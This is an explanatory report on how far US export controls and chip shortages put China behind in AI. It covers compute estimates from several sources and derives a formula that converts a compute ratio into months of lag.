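# How far behind does a shortage of AI chips put China? Converting a compute deficit into months of capability lag

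## What a compute deficit and a capability lag are

Companies build their strongest artificial intelligence models using large numbers of specialised chips. The computing power these chips supply, usually called compute, is scarcer in China than in the United States, partly because since 2022 the American government has restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them. A compute deficit is how much less compute one country or company has than another. A capability lag is the number of months between the leader's best model reaching a given level of ability and the follower's best model reaching the same level.

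Suppose one country has eight times as much compute as another. How many months ahead its best model should be depends on that ratio, but also on which compute is being compared, how fast both countries are adding more, how quickly improvements in method spread from one to the other, and how capability is measured.

The length of the lag matters for policy because the restrictions are meant to protect the US lead. In September 2022 the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, called for "as large a lead as possible" in technologies such as AI. *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide to the Biden-era rules from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats that statement as the mandate for the controls. The aim has since become less clear. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) finds it unresolved whether Washington wants to cap Chinese capability, slow its advance or only shape the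 conditions under which it develops.

### Chips, training and methods

An AI chip performs many simple multiplications and additions at once, and training a language model consists largely of such arithmetic. The model predicts the next token, a fragment of text. The training program compares the prediction with the real text, then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine its output. Each arithmetic operation is a FLOP, short for floating-point operation, and the total number of FLOPs used to train a model is its training compute.

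A common rule of thumb is that training takes six FLOP per parameter per token. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Nvidia's H200 is rated at roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers. At 40% of that speed, one chip performs about 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP in 100 days, so training the model in that time would take about 1,700 chips.

More training compute lets developers use more parameters, more data or both, and prediction error has fallen smoothly as they have increased the two together. The returns diminish, with each further reduction in error requiring developers to multiply compute rather than add a fixed amount, so analysts think in ratios. Developers also use a lot of compute for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the training program rewards success, and for letting a finished model work longer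 on each answer.

Better model designs, cleaner data and better training recipes let a developer reach the same capability with less training compute. This is called algorithmic progress. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. If two developers each use 10²⁶ FLOP, but the first has a method that halves the compute needed for a given result, the first has twice the effective compute, or 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP by the second developer's standard.

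That advantage lasts until the second developer can also use the method. This wait, called the diffusion delay, may be short because researchers publish, change employers and study each other's products. Some companies also release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. A follower can also gain some of a stronger model's capability without the leader's compute through distillation, which means training its own model on the stronger model's outputs or judgements.

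### Four levels of comparison

The compute ratio, R, is the leader's compute divided by the follower's. It is meaningful only for a stated level of compute. The levels are a country's compute stock, which is everything it has at a given date; its compute flow, which is what it adds over a period, normally a year; the compute a single company holds; and the compute used in a single training run. The table gives an invented example, with all chips converted into equivalents of one standard chip.

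| Level | Country A | Country B | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| National stock at the end of the year | 10,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 10 |
| Flow during the year | 6,000,000 | 400,000 | 15 |
| Holdings of the leading AI company | 1,200,000 | 300,000 | 4 |
| Chips in its largest training run (100 days) | 120,000 | 60,000 | 2 |

The figures in the table are consistent with each other. Country A spreads its chips over many companies, while country B's leading company holds 30% of the national stock. That company also commits a fifth of its chips to its largest run, while its rival commits a tenth. For the same two countries in the same year, an analyst would begin with a ratio of 15 when starting from the national flow and a ratio of 2 when starting from the training run.

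The run ratio is the one most closely tied to the capability of a particular model. A company's holdings determine how many experiments its researchers can try and how many customers it can serve during the run. Outside the big run, A's company has 1,080,000 chips left and B's has 240,000, a ratio of 4.5. The flow ratio indicates where the stock ratio is heading. If each country repeated its additions next year, the stock ratio would rise from 10 to 11.4.

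Counting chips is difficult at every level for two reasons. First, chips differ in memory and in the speed of the links between them as well as in arithmetic, so any conversion into standard chips is approximate. Second, a Chinese company can rent or own chips in Malaysia, and these add to China's total only if chips are counted by user rather than by location. This access to chips outside China is a large part of why the export rules have turned towards data centres abroad.

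### Backward-looking and forward-looking lags

On a hypothetical capability scale, the leader scores 160 today and gains one point a month. The follower scores 154 and gains three-quarters of a point a month.

The backward-looking lag is how long ago the leader had the capability that the follower has now. The leader was at 154 six months ago, so this lag is six months. The forward-looking lag is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current capability. The follower is six points behind and improves by three-quarters of a point a month, so this lag is eight months. The two lags are equal only if the follower's future pace matches the leader's past pace. If the follower sped up to 1.5 points a month, it would need only four months.

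The backward-looking lag is measured from past results, within the limits of the scale, while the forward-looking lag is a forecast. Both are the same quantity measured at different dates. When the follower reaches 160 in eight months, the leader will have reached it eight months earlier, so the backward-looking lag will then be eight months. A chip restriction that begins today can therefore lengthen the forward-looking lag without changing today's backward-looking lag, because it affects the follower's future pace.

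The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, measures each model's capability with a single score estimated from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. It uses a method from educational testing. Each benchmark has a difficulty D, the capability at which a model would get half marks, and a slope a, which is how sharply scores change with capability. In its standard form, the method expects a model of capability C to score 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))), and a fitting procedure finds the values of C, D and a that best match all the recorded scores. This puts models on the same scale even if they haven't taken exactly the same tests.

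After the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced its open-weight model Kimi K3 in July 2026, the pseudonymous commentator scaling01 estimated both lags in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). New models arrive at intervals and rarely have identical scores, so scaling01 fitted trend lines to the best American and the best Chinese models. The backward-looking lag was about 6 months. For the forward-looking lag, scaling01 used Claude Mythos Preview, which the American company Anthropic launched in April 2026. The Chinese trend line would reach that model's estimated score in March 2027, a lag of 11 months, with a 90% band from 8.7 to 14.4 months.

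The two figures differ partly because the first compares two trend lines, while the second measures the time to match one very strong model. The starting date also matters, since the 11 months are counted from the launch of Mythos Preview, and counting from July would give a little under eight. The scores are also uncertain, because scaling01 calculated Kimi K3's from preliminary results and converted Mythos Preview's from Anthropic's own version of the index. Despite this uncertainty, it is clear that a lag reported without its direction and starting date could be off by several months.

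### The export controls, 2022 to 2026

The first broad controls, from October 2022, covered advanced chips, the software for designing them, the equipment for manufacturing them and components of that equipment. The chip rule combined a limit on processing power with a limit of 600 gigabytes per second on interconnect speed, the rate at which chips exchange data. Nvidia, the leading American chip designer, responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100 with slower links. These were legal to sell to China and could do most of what the originals could.

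The October 2023 rules closed that gap by replacing the interconnect test with one based on processing power per unit of chip area, which brought the A800 and H800 under control. CSIS reports that the rules also extended licence requirements to 43 more countries to hinder resale through third parties. The chip rule took effect on 17 November, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* (2023). The rules reduced the flow of chips into China but did not remove those already there. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has far less processing power but fast memory, so it is better suited to running models than to training them.

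In December 2024 the US government barred sales to China of high-bandwidth memory from the generation known as HBM2E upwards. This memory is stacked and placed right beside the processor, which would otherwise sit idle when data arrived too slowly. Chinese manufacturers had not yet mastered HBM2E, and Huawei's best AI chips depended on supplies from Samsung, so the rule affected China's domestic chips as well as its imports.

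Policy on finished chips then changed repeatedly. In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, which in practice stopped sales. In July the administration said that it would grant licences. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the H200 is six times as powerful as the H20, which was until then the most powerful chip that Chinese firms could legally buy.

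The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the H200 decision into law on 15 January 2026. The bureau, which writes the Commerce Department's export rules, had previously presumed that it would refuse such licences and now reviews them case by case. Sellers must show that American customers will face no delay, have the chips independently tested in the United States, and send China and Macau no more than half as much of a product as they ship to American users. Tang and Tran note that some researchers estimated these terms would allow just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were likely to make that year.

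Far fewer chips reached China than Washington approved. According to a congressional committee, Washington approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026 (The Straits Times, *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*, 2026). But on 14 July the official in charge of export controls told Congress that H200 exports to China had so far been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). Beijing was holding the chips back because it wants its companies to buy domestic ones. It let in the first H200s only in August, under its own import licences. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that the buyers had to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland.

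By November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong to enter the mainland, and several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each, according to Reuters reporting in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of sales of licensed chips of this generation to Chinese customers in the quarter to 25 October. For 600,000 chips, that would be $4,000 each, a small fraction of an H200's price, so one quarter's sales cannot account for the stock in Hong Kong. Estimates of China's compute differ by hundreds of thousands of chips depending on whether they include chips approved, chips delivered to Hong Kong or only chips in use in mainland data centres.

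On 17 November Nvidia said it was no longer shipping these licensed products to China, and gave no public reason. The January rule remains the basis for H200 licences. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) confirmed in early December that the most advanced American chips are still off limits to Chinese buyers.

The newest restrictions concern chips outside China. In guidance of 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security made clear that sellers need a licence to supply the foreign units of companies headquartered in China (summarised in Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026). The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, extends the controls to rented compute. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a company headquartered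 in China access to a significant volume of computing power. Data centres that already provide such access have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops. It also requires a licence for chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. Linked data centres are counted together. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* equates the limit with about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. It would take about 760 H200s to reach the same limit. Running at 40% of its rated speed, a cluster just under the limit would perform about 2.6 ×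 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days, around one-eightieth of country B's training run in the invented example.

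## How much AI compute the United States and China have

At the end of 2025 Chinese companies had between 5% and 14% of the world's AI compute. The higher figure includes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which the lower one leaves out. Whether analysts count these chips can change the national compute ratio by a factor of nearly three. Analysts also have to decide how many of one chip equal one of another before they can add up a total.

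### Converting unlike chips into one unit

AI compute is usually measured in H100-equivalents, named after an Nvidia chip that began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion operations per second. Huawei's Ascend 910C can't work natively with the relevant 8-bit format, so Epoch AI compares 16-bit speeds instead. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) lists these as 752 trillion operations per second for the 910C and 989 trillion for the H100, so one 910C counts as 0.76 of an H100.

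*Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), uses a larger unit, the B300-equivalent, named after Nvidia's flagship chip of 2025. IFP compares chips by total processing performance, the measure in the American export rules, which makes one B300 equal to 3.8 H100s. On 16-bit numbers, the B300 is only 2.5 times as fast as the H100. The higher figure appears to come from its speed on 4-bit numbers. Conversions between the two units can therefore be off by half, and a measure that credits 4-bit speed favours the country with more of the newest chips.

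Both units measure only peak arithmetic. When a finished model is answering users, the limit is often memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip moves data between its memory and its processor. The H20 counts as 0.15 of an H100, but *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analysis from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, describes it as arguably better than an H100 at running models. The 910C also compares better on bandwidth, with 97% of the H100's.

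Networking matters most in training, where thousands of chips must constantly exchange results. Nvidia connects 72 chips so that each can reach any other at full speed. Huawei plans to ship a system of 8,192 chips at the end of 2026, but distant chips will share connections with less bandwidth. According to Epoch AI, such a system could perform well if the software keeps the heaviest traffic between neighbouring chips, but Huawei doesn't publish the figures needed to judge how well it would perform.

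Software is the main reason Chinese chips perform below their ratings. Nvidia has refined its programming system, CUDA, for more than fifteen years. Developers describe Huawei's equivalent, CANN, as poorly documented and prone to crashes, and Blablová and Rahman report that Huawei sends engineers to large customers to keep it running. When the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it could not complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia.

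In DeepSeek's tests, the 910C reached about 60% of an H100's performance rather than 76%. Using the lower figure for the 650,000 chips of this type that ChinaTalk counts removes about 110,000 H100-equivalents, or 4%, from its total for China. That reduction is small, but a cluster that cannot finish a training run is useless for training, whatever its rated performance.

### National stocks

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) made the earliest of the broad counts in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, counting computers rather than chips. They searched company announcements, an existing ranking of supercomputers and the web for systems built up to early 2025. They included a system if, when it began operating, it had at least 1% of the performance of the world's most powerful AI supercomputer at that time. In their database of about 500 systems, the United States had 75% of total performance,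 five times China's 15%.

The database covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, so the ratio of 5 holds only if the researchers found a similar share of both countries' systems. If they found 20% of American capacity and 10% of Chinese capacity, the true ratio was 2.5, and if those shares were reversed, it was 10. US Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the Chinese figures in Epoch AI's data as lower bounds, because coverage is limited and information about China's computing infrastructure is scarce. This suggests that the true ratio was below 5.

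Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates who owns the AI chips sold by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, using sales figures, company accounts, capital spending and research on data centres. It estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the total at the end of 2025, a share that had been falling, while five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71%. The five American companies therefore owned about 14 times as much as Chinese companies, not counting smuggled or rented chips.

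ChinaTalk tried to count everything Chinese companies could use, by adding four sources of supply.

| Source of China's compute | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Chips bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips used remotely in other countries | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
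| Total | 2,800,000 | 1,800,000 to 4,800,000 |

ChinaTalk's total for China is 14% of the 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates for the world. This is compatible with Epoch AI's 5% for China, because ChinaTalk's legal imports and Huawei chips alone make up 5.8% of the world total. Chips from other Chinese designers, such as Alibaba and Baidu, add 1 percentage point, smuggled chips add 2.3 and rented chips add 5.1. The agreement on legal imports and Huawei chips is weak confirmation, though, because ChinaTalk took most of those figures from Epoch AI. The ends of ChinaTalk's total range are the sums of the four low ends and the four high ends, so a true 90% range would be narrower if the errors in the four estimates are independent.

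The estimates of smuggling rest on court cases, press reports and assumptions about how much goes undetected. For 2024, ChinaTalk adopted an estimate of 140,000 chips from another think tank, CNAS, whose range ran from about 17,500 to 780,000. For 2025, ChinaTalk ran a simulation that drew each uncertain input at random many thousands of times, and the median was 240,000 H100-equivalents. It raised its lower bound after news broke of an alleged plot by executives at the server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China, which increased the median by 30%, to 312,000.

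Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling is higher than ChinaTalk's, at 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Publicly alleged cases alone amount to about 300,000. Trade records offer some independent support. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Using Epoch AI's smuggling estimate instead of ChinaTalk's would raise China's total to about 3 million H100-equivalents.

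Rented compute is the largest item in ChinaTalk's table and has the least evidence behind it. ChinaTalk's estimate combines known projects, mainly in Southeast Asia, with an allowance for undiscovered ones. The largest unknown is a cluster in the Malaysian state of Johor that involves the American company Oracle and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a much wider range, from 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. At 9 million, Chinese companies would be using more compute than American ones, so that figure is only an outer bound. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large training runs, because long distances cause delays. But the heaviest traffic in a training run passes between chips in the same data centre, so distance is a poor reason to exclude them. The November 2026 rule on remote access could reduce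 the compute China rents.

Two other checks give similar totals. A companion ChinaTalk article estimated demand, meaning how much compute China needs to train its models and serve their users. The demand and supply estimates were prepared separately and compared only after both were finished. They came to roughly 2.5 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The demand estimate also has wide margins of error. Its largest item for running models assumes that Chinese businesses use models through programming interfaces at about 40% of the American level, and companies disclose little about that use. A reader of the supply article also pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaFLOP per second at the end of 2025. If that figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, it equals 1.6 million H100s, close to the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk estimates are inside China.

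American cloud companies held about 16 million of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents, about 9 times the 1.8 million inside China. If Chinese companies rented another million from those American companies, counting chips by user would change the comparison to 15 million against 2.8 million, a ratio of about 5.

In the newest count, from October 2026, Epoch AI used customs records and Chinese production data to estimate where AI compute had gone since 2022. The United States received 72% and China about 10%, including the chips China made itself, so the United States received about seven times as much. ChinaTalk's figures give a reasonably close ratio of nine. The best-supported estimate is therefore that the United States has seven to nine times as much AI compute within its borders as China does. This overstates the American advantage in the compute that developers can use, because neither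 source counts chips that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia as China's.

### What each country adds in 2026

Stocks of AI chips go out of date quickly. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that pace, one year's purchases can provide more computing power than all earlier purchases combined.

IFP projected how much AI compute each country would add in 2026 under different export policies. If no American chips enter China, the United States would add 31 times as much as China. IFP assumed that American companies would produce 6.89 million B300-equivalents, most of them at factories in Taiwan, and that customers in the United States would buy three-quarters of those not going to China, or 5.17 million if none go there. For Chinese production, IFP averaged two forecasts for Huawei, 62,000 and 160,000,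 and added 50% for other Chinese designers, which gives 167,000.

Smuggling sharply lowers the ratio of American to Chinese compute. IFP assumed that smugglers would divert 4% of American chips, the share it derived from the CNAS estimate for 2024. China then gains 276,000 B300-equivalents, more than it makes itself, and the ratio falls to 11.7. If chipmakers can't replace the diverted chips, American buyers lose some and the ratio falls to 11.2. The CNAS range runs from 0.5% to 22% of American chips, which gives a ratio between 26 and 3. A ratio near 3 is hard to believe because China would have to smuggle about 5.8 million H100-equivalents in a year, more than three times the top of Epoch AI's range for all smuggling through 2025.

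IFP's other scenarios concern the B30A, a proposed chip for China with half the performance of the B300 at about half the price. In the table, "elastic" supply means that chipmakers produce extra chips to cover at least part of their sales to China, while "inelastic" supply means that every chip sold to China is one fewer for other customers.

| IFP scenario for 2026 | R with elastic supply | R with inelastic supply |
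|---|---|---|
| No American chips reach China | 31 | 31 |
| Exports banned, 4% smuggled | 11.7 | 11.2 |
| China buys 26% of Nvidia's planned output | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| China buys 45% of Nvidia's planned output | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| All American chip designers sell heavily to China | 1.6 | 0.9 |

In the bottom right-hand case, China would acquire 1.1 times as much compute as the United States. This case would require Google and Amazon, which mostly rent out their chips, to start selling them to China in bulk. President Trump declined to allow B30A sales.

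A separate forecast allowed for H200 imports and put China's total for 2026 at 320,000 B300-equivalents, with a 90% range from 150,000 to 600,000. Legal H200s would supply about 60% of this and chips Huawei makes in China about 25%. The rest would be smuggled chips and Ascends made illegally abroad through proxies. IFP's estimate for the United States, 5.17 million, is 16 times China's total, with a range from 9 to 34 times. The forecast implies about 730,000 H200s, fairly close to the 600,000 that were waiting in Hong Kong by November. Its figure for Huawei, 80,000 B300-equivalents (about 300,000 H100-equivalents), now looks much too low.

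### How much Huawei can produce

In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei would make 1.5 million Ascend chips during the year, equal in computing power to 880,000 H100s. It estimated that Nvidia would make 5.9 million chips, equal to 23 million H100s. Huawei's output of computing power would be less than 4% of Nvidia's, and no more than 6% at the extremes of the estimate.

Huawei could exceed production expectations without catching up to Nvidia. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025, included an aggressive case in which Huawei made 800,000 chips that year, double the highest public estimates he had found. Epoch AI now estimates Huawei's 2025 production at that level. Even in that case, Huawei would produce only about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025, falling to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027, because Nvidia's chips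 were improving faster and Nvidia was making more of them.

High-bandwidth memory is the tightest limit on Huawei's output. Before the American controls of December 2024, Chinese companies built up about 13 million foreign memory stacks. Huawei used much of its share in 2025, and Epoch AI expects the rest to run out in 2026. The year's 1.5 million chips divide according to where their memory comes from:

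| Memory supply | Ascend chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower conventional memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Stockpiled foreign memory and memory smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| High-bandwidth memory smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

Only one chip in six uses Chinese high-bandwidth memory. IFP reached a similar figure a year earlier, when it calculated that China's 2026 output of such memory could supply 275,000 Ascend 910Cs. Half of Huawei's chips avoid the shortage by using conventional memory, which gives them about half the H100's bandwidth. These chips are better suited to the first stage of answering a request, when the model processes the user's text, than to the second, when it generates the reply.

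Processors are less of a constraint, partly because Huawei obtained a large supply from Taiwan. Each 910C contains two dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. IFP reports that Huawei illicitly had TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, make 2.9 million dies, enough for 1.45 million 910Cs. Blablová and Rahman write that TSMC officially made the chips for another Chinese company, Sophgo, then halted the shipments and reported the matter to the authorities. IFP doubted whether China had yet made such chips at home in volume, because every 910C that analysts were known to have taken apart by late 2025 contained foreign dies and memory.

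Huawei's 950 series depends much more on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. SMIC lacks the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits, so it cannot pack transistors as densely as TSMC, and more of its dies have defects. Estimates of the share of dies that work vary widely. Blablová and Rahman cite less than 50%, compared with TSMC's 90%, while the reports IFP cites for Ascend chips range from 5% to 20%. The research firm SemiAnalysis nevertheless estimated that Huawei would need at most 20,000 of SMIC's 45,000 advanced wafers a month to make millions of dies. If that is right, China can make more processors than it has memory for.

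China's memory makers are expanding, but from a very low base. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, it would produce about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output (3.2% if measured by memory bandwidth). On optimistic assumptions, Huawei's output could reach 12 to 18 million by 2030, less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028.

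Updating IFP's projection with the September estimates lowers the ratio of American to Chinese compute from 31 to 21, before counting imports or smuggling. Nvidia's 23 million H100-equivalents, at the 63% market share that IFP assumed, imply 36.5 million from all American designers, of which the United States gets 27.4 million. Huawei's 880,000, plus half as much again from other Chinese designers, bring China's total to 1.32 million. Both countries are producing more than IFP projected, but China's output exceeds its projection by a larger factor. Adding the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, each of which matches an H100 in arithmetic speed, lowers the ratio to 14. If smugglers also divert 4% of American chips, it falls to 8.

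On these figures, the United States would have between 8 and 14 times as much AI compute inside its borders as China at the end of 2026, compared with 9 times a year earlier. Whether the American advantage grows during the year therefore depends mainly on smuggling and on how many H200s Beijing lets in.

### Companies and data centres

Public data on individual companies are weaker than national data. Google owns about 5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI, or roughly five times the legally acquired compute of all Chinese companies combined. Epoch AI treats Chinese customers as a single group, so its figures can't be used to estimate how far behind any one of them is. Ownership is also a poor measure of how much compute developers can use, because OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they run on, and Google's AI researchers share its chips with the rest of the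 company and its cloud customers.

Much of each country's compute does not go to the developers of the strongest models. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (You, 2026) makes this point about the world as a whole. Blablová and Rahman describe China's domestic supply as divided among dozens of developers, so China has not obviously concentrated its chips as country B did in the invented example.

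Individual sites are easier to measure, since satellites can photograph their cooling equipment. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia holds 81,000 H100-equivalents in Ascend 910B and 910C chips. Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has 14 times that capacity. At 40% of its rated speed, the Horinger site would still perform about 2.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, more than country B's largest run in the example. Software problems could make 40% hard to reach. This comparison of sites excludes any larger clusters that Chinese companies rent abroad.

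The table sets out the ratios by level. Where a source gives only national shares or quantities, R is the result of dividing them.

| Level and date | R | Uncertainty | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock of AI supercomputers by location, early 2025 | 5 | 2.5 to 10 if coverage of the two countries differs by a factor of two | Pilz and colleagues |
| Stock by owner, end of 2025 | 14 | Five American companies against all Chinese ones; excludes smuggled chips | Epoch AI |
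| Stock inside China against American cloud companies' stock, end of 2025 | 9 | 5 to 14, mainly from smuggling | ChinaTalk |
| Stock by user, end of 2025 | 5 | 3 to 9, mainly from rental and smuggling | ChinaTalk |
| Compute received since 2022 by location, October 2026 | 7 | Depends on customs records; chips rented abroad count where they stand | Epoch AI |
| Flow in 2026 without imports or smuggling, projected in 2025 | 31 | 22 to 56 across forecasts of Huawei's output | IFP |
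| Flow in 2026 with smuggling, projected in 2025 | 11 to 12 | 3 to 26 across the CNAS range | IFP |
| Flow in 2026, revised with September estimates | 8 to 21 | 21 without American chips; 8 with 600,000 H200s and 4% smuggled | Epoch AI and IFP |
| Nvidia's output against Huawei's, 2026 | 26 | At least 17 | Epoch AI |
| Google's holdings against any one Chinese company's, end of 2025 | At least 5 | Excludes smuggled and rented chips | Epoch AI |
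| Colossus 2 against Horinger, November 2026 | 14 | Rated speed only; excludes sites rented abroad | Epoch AI |

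## The arithmetic that turns a compute ratio into months

Converting any of these ratios into a backward-looking lag in months requires an estimate of how fast the leader's compute has been growing.

Suppose that the compute used in the leader's largest training runs grows fivefold each year, that the follower's runs use a fifth as much as the leader's, and that only compute matters. The follower is then where the leader was a year ago, so the lag is 12 months. If the follower had a twenty-fifth as much compute, the lag would be 24 months. The lag grows with the logarithm of the ratio of the leader's compute to the follower's, so at this rate of growth each doubling of the ratio adds about five months.

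Better methods also reduce the compute needed for a given result. If they cut it to a third each year, the leader's effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and the leader covers a fivefold gap in about seven months. The lag is therefore about seven months if the follower has the same methods, and longer if the follower gets them late.

### Deriving the formula

Let c be the factor by which the leader's training compute grows each year, and a the factor by which its methods improve each year (this a is unrelated to the slope in the ECI formula). R is the ratio of the two developers' training compute, and d is the diffusion delay in years. We measure effective compute as a multiple of what the leader has at time zero.

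1. After t years, the leader's effective compute is (ac)^t.
2. The follower has 1/R of the leader's compute. Its methods are the ones the leader had d years earlier, so they are less efficient by a factor of a^d. Its effective compute is (ac)^t / (R × a^d).
3. The lag L is the time in which the leader's effective compute grows by the whole of that deficit, so (ac)^L = R × a^d.
4. Taking natural logarithms and dividing by ln(ac) gives the lag in years:

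**L = (ln R + d ln a) / ln(ac)**

For example, if R = 8, c = 5, a = 3 and the delay is half a year, the follower's methods are less efficient by a factor of 3^0.5, or 1.7, so its total deficit is 8 × 1.7, or about 14. The leader's effective compute grows 15-fold in a year, so it takes 11.6 months to grow 14-fold.

If methods spread immediately, d is zero and the formula becomes L = ln R / ln(ac). If the follower's methods are instead as old as its capabilities, d = L, the ln a terms cancel, and L = ln R / ln c. In that case the follower has the compute and methods the leader had L years ago, and the pace at which methods improve does not affect the lag.

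The table applies the formula with c = 5 and a = 3. Its entries are calculated values, not measured lags or published forecasts.

| R | Methods spread at once (d = 0) | Six-month delay | Methods as old as capabilities (d = L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 months | 6 months | 5 months |
| 5 | 7 months | 10 months | 12 months |
| 10 | 10 months | 13 months | 17 months |
| 31 | 15 months | 18 months | 26 months |

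Each month of delay in receiving better methods adds only 0.4 months to the lag, because at these rates methods account for about 40% of the leader's progress and compute for the rest. Even with equal compute, a follower that received every method six months late would be 2.4 months behind.

The lag can exceed the figure in the last column. At R = 2, a six-month delay makes it slightly longer. Six months ago the leader had less than half of its present compute, so a follower with half of the leader's present compute is further behind in methods than in capabilities.

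Evidence on the length of the delay comes mostly from individual cases. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) cites a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several other developers followed within months. Even a developer that understood a new method on the day of release would have to run the training, which might take three months. A delay of three to seven months adds one to three months to the lags in the first column.

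### How fast training compute grows

The value c = 5 comes from Epoch AI's count of the compute used to train AI models up to May 2024. For notable models of all kinds, compute grew 4.1-fold a year from 2010. For the ten largest language models at any given time, it grew about fivefold a year from mid-2020, with a 90% interval from 3.1 to 7.3. Epoch AI recommends summarizing the growth as four- to fivefold a year.

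Epoch AI checked this rate by projecting forward from GPT-3, which OpenAI trained with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP and released in May 2020. If training compute grew fourfold a year, the largest model would have used 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP by December 2023, and if it grew fivefold, 8 × 10²⁵. Google announced Gemini Ultra that month, and Epoch AI estimates that training it took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is within that range.

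The 90% interval for compute growth affects the lag most when methods spread slowly. For a compute ratio of R = 10, if China's methods are as old as its capabilities, the lag is 24 months if compute grows 3.1-fold a year and 14 months if it grows 7.3-fold.

Growth in training compute may also have slowed since the count ended. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that capabilities had risen over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Developers publish little about the compute they use after the initial training on text, especially for reinforcement learning, so the total may have grown faster than the visible part. If c has fallen to 2, a country with a tenth of the leader's compute and methods as old as its capabilities would be 40 months behind.

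### How fast methods improve

The usual figure of threefold a year comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They collected the scores of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on predicting text from Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank, an older collection used for language research. They started with a scaling law, an equation that relates prediction error to the number of parameters and the amount of training data. They then added terms that let each parameter and token become more useful every year, and fitted the equation to the scores.

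The compute needed to reach a given level of prediction performance halved every 8.4 months (95% interval: 4.5 to 14.3 months). That is a 2.7-fold improvement a year (1.8 to 6.3). The estimate excludes everything developers do to a model after its initial training, including reasoning. Epoch AI reports that a later calculation with updated data widened the interval for the yearly improvement to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold.

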